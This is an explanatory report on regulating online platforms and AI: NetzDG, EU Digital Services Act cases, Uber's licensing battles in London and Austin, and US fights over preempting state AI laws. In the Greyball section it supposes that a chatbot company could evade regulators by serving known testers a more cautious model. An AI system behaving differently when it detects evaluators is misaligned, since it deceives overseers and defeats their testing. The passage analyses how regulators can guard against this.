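Kenneth Zeran would have had a better case in Europe. Under an EU directive of 2000, a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for an illegal post it doesn't know about, but it loses that protection if it learns of the post and leaves it up. American judges had refused to read Section 230 that way when Zeran sued AOL. The directive gave companies a reason to act on complaints, but it set no deadline and put nobody in charge of checking how they handled complaints as a whole. Germany introduced deadlines in 2017. The EU later required very large services to study the harms their own design may cause, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them for doing it badly.

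### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, applied in full from January 2018. It covered profit-making social networks with at least 2 million registered users in Germany. The Act listed about twenty existing speech crimes, such as incitement to hatred and the display of Nazi symbols, and required companies to act on complaints about them. Companies had 24 hours to remove or block a post that was "manifestly unlawful" and generally seven days for other unlawful posts. Those that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish regular reports on them. A company could be fined up to €50 million for failing to run a proper complaints system, but not for a single wrong decision.

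Critics predicted that companies would delete too much. A company risked a fine if it regularly left illegal posts online but not if it deleted legal ones, and 24 hours is a short time to decide whether a joke amounts to incitement. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar deadline for this reason.

The companies' own reports do not settle whether the critics were right. In the first half of 2018, complaints under the Act covered 264,818 items on Twitter, 214,827 on YouTube and 1,704 on Facebook. Twitter removed 11% of them, YouTube 27% and Facebook 21%, according to *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019). Companies that deleted every reported item would have had much higher rates, but these rates do not show how many of the deleted posts were legal.

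Facebook's figure was so low partly because users had trouble finding its NetzDG form. Most of them used the ordinary "report" button, and Facebook didn't count those complaints. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million, 4% of the maximum, for the incomplete report.

Researchers disagree about whether the Act led to excessive removal. The German government's evaluation in 2020 found no sign of it on a large scale. Marc Liesching and colleagues, who studied the Act's use in practice a year later, thought it likely, and noted that companies deleted most posts under their own rules, often without assessing them under German law. The think tank The Future of Free Speech tested for it more directly in 2024 by collecting comments from Facebook pages and YouTube channels, recording which ones later disappeared, and assessing whether those had been illegal. In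 Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal.

Those percentages are weak evidence of NetzDG's effect, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. In France and Sweden, which had no such deadlines in force, at least 87% of the deleted comments were also legal. Companies evidently remove a lot of lawful speech even without deadlines, because their own rules forbid more than the law does.

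The evidence of a benefit is better. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, found that German posts became less hateful after the Act took effect. It also found that hate crimes against refugees fell more in places where far-right social media was more popular, by a further 1% for each standard deviation of popularity. The effect is small, but few studies of content moderation have found any effect on violence.

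### What the Digital Services Act requires

Germany dropped most of NetzDG in May 2024 in favour of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The DSA still requires a host to act on illegal posts it knows about, but it sets no 24-hour deadline. A platform must also explain a removal to the user and offer an appeal. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Nearly half of the companies with such services are not American (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026.

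The strict duties follow a yearly cycle that starts with a systemic risk assessment. The company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the serious risks that arise from its service's design, its algorithms or the way people use the service. The risks the DSA names include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health, children and users' mental wellbeing. The company must then reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its recommendations or checking users' ages. It hires and pays an independent auditor to examine whether it has met its duties, and later publishes the results.

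Outsiders can check this work in some ways. A very large service must give researchers access to data, keep a public library of the advertisements it shows and explain its algorithms to regulators. It must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervision. National regulators supervise smaller services and advise the Commission through a joint board.

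Regulating systems instead of single posts changes what a regulator has to prove. Enforcing a removal deadline requires deciding whether particular posts were illegal. Under the DSA, the Commission can instead show that a company did not look properly for a foreseeable risk, or found one and did too little about it. The Commission does not have to trace an injury to the service. New Mexico's deception claims against Meta had a similar advantage.

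### From a request for information to a fine

A case usually begins with a request for information. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can open formal proceedings and then issue preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach so that the company can reply. A final decision may carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and an order to change the service. For Meta, 6% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion. The company must then submit an action plan and faces daily penalties if it does not comply. Peers adds that a ban requires, in essence, a refusal to remove illegal content, and that a court must be involved.

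A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision. The Commission then gets the product changed sooner but does not rule on whether the old version broke the law.

The Commission has used the early steps freely. In the first year of full operation, it sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine more proceedings (European Commission, 2025). Cullen International (2024) found that by September 2024 only two very large providers had not yet received formal questions. Fines are much rarer. The European Commission's list of supervised services, as of 6 November 2026, shows proceedings over 13 services and three fines, totalling €870 million. One fine went to X, a social media company, and the other two went to the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress.

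### The fine on X

The Commission opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. X's blue checkmark used to mean Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account. After Elon Musk bought the company, anyone could buy a checkmark, and the Commission considered this deceptive because users might trust an impostor. It also found that X's advertising library was inadequate and that the company kept public data from researchers.

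X has since changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Under an action plan that the Commission accepted on 15 July 2026, X has six months to make its advertising library faster and easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. An independent auditor will then assess the changes, and X must follow any recommendations in full.

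In June, the national regulators on the joint board told the Commission that the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges. The Commission still accepted the plan, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The deadline is mid-January 2027, 37 months after the case opened.

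### How long a case takes

By early December 2026, six DSA cases had ended with a company bound to make changes, through either commitments or an accepted action plan.

| Company and subject | Case opened | Company bound to change | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress: illegal products and transparency | 14 March 2024 | Commitments, 18 June 2025 | 15 |
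| TikTok: advertising library | 19 February 2024 | Commitments, 5 December 2025 | 22 |
| Temu: risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | Plan accepted 26 October 2026, after a €200 million fine | 24 |
| X: checkmarks, advertising library, data access | 18 December 2023 | Plan accepted 15 July 2026, after a €120 million fine | 31 |
| Meta: reporting posts and appealing removals | 30 April 2024 | Commitments, 3 December 2026 | 31 |

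The median is 23 months, and the change itself often comes later. AliExpress received the largest fine so far, €550 million, on 20 July 2026, 28 months after its case opened and 13 months after it had settled other parts of the case. The American states were no faster than the Commission. They sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026.

The first TikTok case went quickly for reasons that rarely apply. TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain, rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends with points they could exchange for vouchers. The DSA requires a very large service to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and TikTok had not submitted an assessment, so the Commission had hardly anything to investigate. It announced that it intended to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself two days later. TikTok also gave up little, because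 the programme was new and ran in only two countries.

Changing the main feed would cost a company much more, and the Commission would find it much harder to prove that the feed breaks the law.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

In February 2024, the Commission opened a broad case against TikTok. That April and May, it opened a narrower case against TikTok and two against Meta (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024, *Digital Services Act Roundup*). It did not issue preliminary findings on these companies' feeds and children's accounts until 2026.

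In July the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design, having reached a similar view of TikTok in February. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). These include the features that Judge Biedscheid left alone in New Mexico, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230. Neither applies in Europe, and the DSA expressly covers algorithms, so the Commission could order changes that he thought he had no power to order.

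A second set of findings against TikTok, also in July, concerned privacy settings that left children's accounts open to adults, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to shield the privacy of children's accounts* (2026). A third set, on 6 November, concerned what the Commission calls rabbit holes. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this as potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. Because the suspected harm comes from repeated exposure to videos that may each be lawful and harmless, a deadline for removing posts could not address it.

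On 3 December the Commission turned to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It found that millions of them had appeared billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are and share warning signs with banks. On the same day it secured the commitments in the table. These oblige Meta to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content* (2026).

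All these findings are provisional. Meta and TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply, and neither has yet received a fine under the DSA.

### Whether companies are grading their own work

A common criticism of the DSA is that companies describe their own risks, choose the remedies and pay the auditor. Temu's 2024 risk assessment, for example, relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about Temu itself. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a dangerous chemical or had small parts that could suffocate a child. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers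 would come across illegal items.

Meta did identify the risk of scam advertisements, but the Commission found that the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly reports. A company can evidently complete the whole yearly cycle, including the audit, while the harm continues.

The Commission can punish a poor assessment as a breach in itself, as it did with Temu. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, presents the year's cases as tests of the companies' risk assessments. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *The Commission takes the lead*, identifies risk assessment and transparency as the Commission's two priorities. A written assessment is useful even if it is wrong, because it commits the company to an estimate that others can check.

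But outsiders have to do the checking, and some products are easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure the chemicals in a toy, and it could test the same kinds of product again after Temu has carried out its plan to see whether the site had become safer. There is no comparable test for a video feed. Researchers would need to see what TikTok recommends to different people and, ideally, what happens when it recommends something else. TikTok can run that experiment whenever it likes, but outsiders depend on the data it gives them. The research access that X agreed to may therefore matter more in the long run than its new checkmark label. Critics who say the platforms are grading themselves are right about the reports taken alone, and they will be right about the whole system wherever outsiders cannot get the data.

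### The free-speech objection and American pressure

American officials say the DSA amounts to censorship, and President Trump used that word about the fine on X. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department imposed sanctions on five people, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had promoted and first enforced the law.

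The Commission fined X over its checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, and it fined Temu for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. Neither company had to delete anyone's opinions, so the charge of censorship does not fit the fines whose grounds are known.

The objection is more serious for the open cases. The part of the 2023 investigation of X that covers illegal content and disinformation is unfinished. A case about TikTok's handling of Romania's 2024 presidential election had produced no preliminary findings by early November 2026. The rabbit-hole case concerns lawful videos. "Civic discourse" and "mental well-being" are broad terms, and a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may decide to show fewer lawful posts on any subject likely to cause trouble. NetzDG created the same one-sided incentive, though its maximum fine was smaller for a company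 of Meta's size.

Defenders of the DSA can reply that it also protects users against their platform. A user who loses a post can demand a reason and appeal, and Meta's new commitments should make that easier. This reply is convincing for deleted posts but weaker for a ranking change that affects everybody a little, because no single user will notice it or have anything definite to appeal. Here too, researchers with access to the data would be better placed than users to notice the change.

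X and Musk asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the fine, and in September the US government applied to join the case on their side. Its application is mostly about jurisdiction. The provider of X in the EU is an Irish company, but the Commission also held its American parent and Musk responsible. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Commission based the fine on the turnover of either X Holdings or all the businesses Musk controls, treated as one unit. The department objects that this brings in Musk as a private person and American companies that have nothing to do with X. It also argues that regulators should not normally disregard a company's corporate structure to hold its shareholders responsible.

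If only the Irish subsidiary's turnover counted, a company could lower its maximum fine by booking revenue elsewhere. Counting everything Musk owns would make the maximum depend partly on businesses that make rockets and cars. The Commission could instead defend a middle position and count the turnover of the group that runs the service.

This is the first challenge to a DSA fine to reach the court. When the United States applied to join the case, the judges had not announced whether they would admit it. They turned down a similar American request in Apple's dispute over €13 billion of Irish tax. The court has so far supported the Commission on which services count as very large, rejecting challenges from Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat. Zalando and Amazon have appealed.

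Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that a DSA case would not affect the trade talks with Washington (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Since then the Commission has opened a case against Booking.com and issued the latest findings against TikTok and Meta, so the pressure has not stopped enforcement. It may still have made the Commission slower or more lenient, but outsiders can't see the cases it decided not to open.

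### Websites that refuse to pay

The three companies that the Commission has fined all have an establishment in Ireland or the Netherlands, so the Commission has an entity in the EU to collect from. A service with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, as the games platform Roblox did in the Netherlands. Germany found it harder to enforce NetzDG against the messaging service Telegram, which is based in Dubai. The authorities struggled even to deliver letters to Telegram before fining it just over €5 million in 2022.

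Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 runs into this problem more often, because it applies to small foreign websites as well as large ones. Like the DSA, it requires risk assessments. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day, for ignoring its requests for information, including one for the site's risk assessment. 4chan refused to pay. It and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that British law cannot override the First Amendment for companies with no presence in Britain.

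American courts do not normally collect another country's penalties, so a larger fine would make no difference to a site with no staff or money in Britain. Ofcom can instead ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with the site, or internet providers to block it. Those orders work because they bind businesses that Britain can reach. But blocking a site also cuts British users off from its lawful posts, and users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

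## Uber's entry into cities and the power to refuse a licence

A taxi regulator is in a stronger position than Ofcom was against 4chan, because a ride-hailing company needs cars on local streets. Most large cities require a licence to send cars to passengers, and officials can refuse one. Uber's early strategy was to become so popular that officials would be afraid to refuse it a licence.

### Launching before the law was settled

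Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. Within months, city and state regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service, so it dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2012 two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, began signing up ordinary people to drive passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon did the same. That November, California's Public Utilities Commission fined the three companies $20,000 each, which was small compared with what they stood to gain.

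*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) applies its title to businesses in which "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". Such a company works in legal grey areas, grows until it is "too big to ban", and mobilises its users for political support. Uber was well suited to this because it had investors' money to pay for fast growth and could use its app to ask every rider in a city to write to the mayor.

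There is a democratic case for the strategy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) identifies overlooked opportunities for "democratic feedback" in it, since the public can judge a service it has used. But riders notice on every trip that the service is cheap and quick, while they notice missing insurance only after a crash. Their support is therefore poor evidence that the service is safe, though it is good evidence that the service is convenient.

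In September 2013 the California commission created a legal category for the companies, the "transportation network company". Each company needed a state licence, insurance of at least $1 million per incident, criminal background checks on drivers, vehicle inspections and driver training. The commission did not cap the number of cars or set fares, as cities commonly do for taxis, so the companies got most of what they wanted.

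The insurance rule left a gap when drivers were waiting for a request. On New Year's Eve 2013 an Uber driver in San Francisco hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. He was logged in to the app but had no passenger and was not on his way to one, and Uber said the accident was therefore not its responsibility. The following year California extended compulsory insurance to this waiting time. The change settled in advance who would pay, so later victims did not have to establish it in court.

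### Greyball

Where Uber had no permission to operate, inspectors would order a ride and penalise the driver who turned up. Uber responded with Greyball, a tool that used location, payment and other data to guess which customers were officials. The app then showed those customers cars that did not exist, or no cars at all. The New York Times revealed the tool in March 2017 with the help of current and former Uber employees. Uber said that it also used Greyball against people who threatened drivers, but within days it promised to stop using it against regulators. Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had refused 29 ride requests from city inspectors over two weeks in December 2014.

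The inspectors in Portland could have concluded that few Uber cars were running, because they were collecting evidence through Uber's own software and the company had worked out who they were. New Mexico's decoy accounts on Facebook and Instagram produced good evidence because Meta did not treat them differently from real children's accounts. A chatbot company could mislead regulators in the same way as Uber by sending a known tester's questions to a more cautious version of its model. A regulator can guard against this by testing through accounts the company cannot recognise, demanding internal records and protecting employees who report deception.

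### London's two refusals

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab firms, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, how it obtained drivers' medical and background checks, and how it had explained Greyball. More than 800,000 people signed a petition against the decision, and the prime minister, Theresa May, called it disproportionate. TfL did not back down under this pressure, which was the kind of lobbying Pollman and Barry describe.

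| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | TfL grants a licence | 5 years |
| September 2017 | TfL refuses renewal | – |
| June 2018 | Chief Magistrate grants a licence on appeal | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL grants a licence while it investigates | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses renewal | – |
| September 2020 | Magistrates' court grants a licence on appeal | 18 months |
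| March 2022 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |

At the first appeal, Uber accepted that TfL had been right to refuse the licence but argued that it had since reformed. It won a 15-month licence that was effectively probationary, with conditions that included regular independent reports on its compliance. A cab drivers' group tried to overturn the licence in the High Court and failed (*The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court*, 2019).

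The main cause of the second refusal was a fault in the app. According to Transport for London (TfL)'s *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, a change to Uber's systems let unauthorised drivers upload their photos to other drivers' accounts. A passenger who checked the photo would see that it matched the driver, although TfL had licensed somebody else. Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) reported that 24 people used other drivers' accounts this way, making 14,788 trips.

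TfL depended on Uber to tell it about this. When Uber found the first case, in late 2018, it dismissed the driver and sent TfL the required form, which did not mention fraud. Uber changed the software, assumed that this had solved the problem, and in May 2019 gave TfL the same impression, although its staff were still investigating. Its engineers had misunderstood the fault, so one audit missed 13 drivers, a failure that Uber's regional manager called "a disaster". Uber needed four audits to find all 24 people. Passengers' complaints were little help, because 97% to 98% of reports that the wrong driver had turned up were mistaken.

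London's taxi drivers' association alleged a cover-up. The judge, Tanweer Ikram, found "misplaced optimism" and no attempt to mislead. But TfL had been as badly informed as if Uber had lied. A regulator that relies on a company's reports needs protection against mistakes as well as dishonesty.

### What Uber changed, and why

By the second appeal, Uber had made many changes. It suspended drivers as soon as it suspected document fraud, where it had previously let them keep working during an investigation. Staff checked each document at least four times, and some insurers sent certificates directly to Uber so that drivers could not alter them. Uber also tightened how it handled complaints that the wrong driver had turned up, tested software changes more thoroughly and added an IT testing expert to its London board. Consultants hired by TfL confirmed that Uber had fixed the weaknesses in its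 software process.

The threat worked partly because Uber had to show that it was "fit and proper" to hold a licence, while TfL, unlike K.G.M. in her case against Meta, did not have to prove an injury. Uber was also unwilling to give up London, where it had 45,000 drivers and 3 million customers. When it sold shares to the public in 2019, it disclosed that London and four other metropolitan areas had brought in 24% of its ride bookings the year before. TfL had already shown that it would refuse a licence despite a huge petition, and the government did not change TfL's powers.

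Uber never had to leave London, though, as it kept operating while it appealed (Mason, 2020, *Uber given new licence to operate in London after appeal*). The law required the court to decide whether Uber was fit at the time of the hearing, not whether TfL had been right ten months earlier. This gave Uber a strong reason to reform quickly, but also meant a refusal did it little harm if it reformed in time. Ikram ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

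Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, stress that Uber committed these breaches while on probation. They represented the taxi drivers' association in the case, but they have a point. If a company can fail its probation and then receive a longer licence, it may expect every refusal to end in another chance. But closing Uber would have put tens of thousands of drivers out of work over faults it had largely corrected. A short licence lets a regulator postpone that choice and requires the company to make its case again when the licence runs out.

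The evidence that passengers became safer is encouraging but incomplete. Uber's breaches of the regulations fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. People took far fewer trips in the later quarter because of Britain's first coronavirus lockdown. But even if trips had dropped by 80%, the old rate per trip would have produced 11 breaches, so the lockdown probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The figures also cover only breaches that somebody found. An audit in late 2019 revealed that Uber had failed to deactivate three drivers after complaints of sexual misconduct in 2016 and 2017, and that they had continued to work.

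### Austin's voters and the Texas legislature

In December 2015 the city council in Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft already searched criminal records by name, but a driver can give a false name. The companies forced a referendum on the city's rules and spent more than $8 million on it. On 7 May 2016, 56% of voters chose to keep them, and two days later both companies left Austin.

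Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting, including the local non-profit RideAustin, took over much of the business. Uber and Lyft turned to the state legislature, and in May 2017 Texas moved the licensing of ride-hailing companies from cities to the state. The new law overrode Austin's rules and required background checks but not fingerprints. Both companies returned to Austin at once.

Uber could do without the Austin market for a year, and accepting the city's fingerprint checks might have encouraged other cities to require them. It accepted fingerprint checks in New York, a much larger market. Austin was also in a weaker position than London because the state government was willing to override the city's rules, which is known as preemption.

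Supporters of the Texas law reasonably argued that a separate licence for each city is a burden, especially for small companies, because drivers cross city boundaries all day. But the state could have issued a single licence and still let cities add a fingerprint check. Preemption also ended a useful experiment after one year, which was too short to find out whether fingerprinting reduced assaults, and no Texas city could test it afterwards.

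### The campaign to override state AI laws

AI companies and their allies in Washington have been seeking a similar override from Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump sought the same result through an executive order, which created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

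In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's argument is strong because only the Constitution and valid federal law can override a state law, and Congress has not passed a statute on the subject.

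However, pressure can work without a statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on giving notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes how other states have continued to pass AI laws.

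Congress has considered several bargains over preempting state AI laws. In June the White House offered to support online safety laws, including age verification, in return for preemption (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). The same month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

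In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers the developers of the most powerful models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Act would stop states from adding their own requirements for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. This provision targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

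By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and the state laws it would override remained in effect. A new House with a Democratic majority convenes in January. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in force. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### One national rule or fifty

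In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks of AI cross state lines and that a bipartisan law would last. Uniform rules matter more for AI models than they did for taxis, because Uber could fingerprint drivers in one city and not in the next, while a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If one large state requires a test before release, it affects people in every other state, who had no vote on the requirement.

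More than 200 state legislators, split almost equally between the parties, asked Congress in June to drop preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Their main worry was that a freeze would stop them from responding as AI changes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

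The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also favours a federal floor, which would address much of this criticism. Developers would still not get the single rule they want, because the strictest large state could set the standard for everyone. Courts would also have to decide which state laws were "more protective", which might be hard for a law that requires fewer but tougher audits.

The FRONTIER Act's division of work is sensible in principle. Testing a powerful model for catastrophic risks takes expertise that few states have, and repeating the tests in fifty states would add little. Harms from use, such as discrimination by a biased hiring tool, occur in particular places, and states that try different remedies can learn from one another. The case for a national rule is much weaker if it does little, because Congress would then have removed the states' protections without replacing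 them.

### The AI industry's political money

The AI industry has relied more on donors than on its users. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

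Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

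The money may still have had an effect, because candidates may avoid a subject to keep a rich group from attacking them, and vote counts would not reveal that. But the AI industry lacked the popular support that had helped Uber. Riders signed petitions because a city was threatening to take away something they used. Few state AI laws would take a chatbot away from anybody, so its users have little reason to defend the company. Many voters were unhappy about AI, and on the same night they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But Uber and Lyft also lost an expensive vote in Austin, and a year later the state legislature gave them what they wanted.

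### Which AI products a regulator could stop

Some AI products need local permission, much as Uber did. Driverless cars use public roads, and California requires permits for them. A company generally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration to sell software that diagnoses disease, and hospitals have good reason not to buy unauthorised software. A city can regulate employers that use hiring software, wherever the seller is. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit. AI agents that spend money need access to banks and payment companies, which already hold licences and could refuse agents that fail a safety check.

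A chatbot needs no local staff or vehicles, but its owner may still want to keep a market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check for new users and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek told the same authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop too. But DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so Italians could run the model on their own computers or use it through another company.

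The FRONTIER Act would give the government power over the developer itself. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Independent examiners with access to the largest developers' internal records would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, so the government would not rely only on what the developer chose to tell it.

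This power would be weaker than TfL's, because Uber had to justify a new licence when its old one expired, whereas under the bill the Secretary would have to justify a new suspension when the old one expired, after 45 days if provisional and 90 if final. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove the danger of a model that its developer understands far better. An order could also stop a developer from using or improving a model whose weights it had already published, but could not recall the copies.

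## Are drivers employees? California, Britain and the European Union

Transport for London could refuse Uber a licence over unsafe trips, but it had no power over what Uber paid its drivers, which depended on how the law classified them. The highest courts of Britain and Spain and an appeals court in California all ruled against ride-hailing or delivery companies on worker classification. In each place, companies still kept at least part of the old arrangement, in some cases for years.

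### What depends on the answer

A California employer pays payroll and unemployment taxes, insures its workers against injury, and must follow rules on minimum wages, overtime and breaks. A business that hires independent contractors avoids these costs, but the contractors get none of the protections, and the public may have to support them and their families, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018). Dynamex, a courier company, treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it converted them all to contractors because managers concluded this would save money. The drivers who sued said they were doing essentially the same work as before.

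Uber and Lyft called their drivers contractors. In California they paid nothing for the time drivers spent logged in without a passenger, offered no overtime or sick pay, and left drivers to cover fuel, repairs and phone bills. A rival that employed its drivers would have had to charge more or earn less.

Many drivers like the arrangement because they can work whenever they want. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2020), an expert for Uber pointed to evidence that more than half of its drivers worked 12 hours a week or less. An expert for Lyft testified that a flexible schedule mattered to 91% of its drivers. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's records of when drivers chose to log in to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at different hours. It concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much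 from working this way as they would from a less flexible job. Chen had worked for Uber, but the finding fits what drivers say.

Counting drivers makes the work look more casual than counting hours does. Suppose 80 drivers work 10 hours a week and 20 drivers work 40 hours. Four in five drivers are part-timers, but the full-timers do half the driving. The full-timers also need sick pay and insurance the most.

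Employment law allows flexible hours, but an employer has to pay drivers for waiting time, so it has a reason to limit how many log in when business is slow. A company that pays only for trips has a reason to let more drivers log in, because extra idle drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost it nothing. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2020) told voters that drivers would have less choice about when, where and how much to work if they became employees.

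### California's ABC test

Before *Dynamex*, California courts often weighed a long list of factors whose importance varied from case to case, so a company could argue that its case was different. For rules on wages and hours, the state's Supreme Court replaced this approach with a three-part test that other states already used. Under that test, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves all three parts.

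| Part | What the company must prove | How it applies to an Uber driver in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The worker is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in fact | Drivers chose their hours, routes and trips, but Uber set base fares and could remove drivers with low ratings |
| B | The work is outside the usual course of its business | Drivers carried passengers for a company that advertised "a reliable ride in minutes" |
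| C | The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind | A driver with an established car service might qualify, but one who had only opened an Uber account would not |

Part B is the hardest for Uber to meet. The Supreme Court's example of work outside a company's usual business was a plumber fixing a leak in a shop. Its example of work within that business was a cake decorator working regularly for a bakery. Uber argued that it was a technology company and that drivers and passengers were both its customers. Its contract with drivers stated that each side "provides a service outside the usual course of business of the other", which is almost the wording of part B. Judges had rejected Uber's argument in earlier cases, and one federal judge wrote in 2015 that Uber "does not simply sell software; it sells rides".

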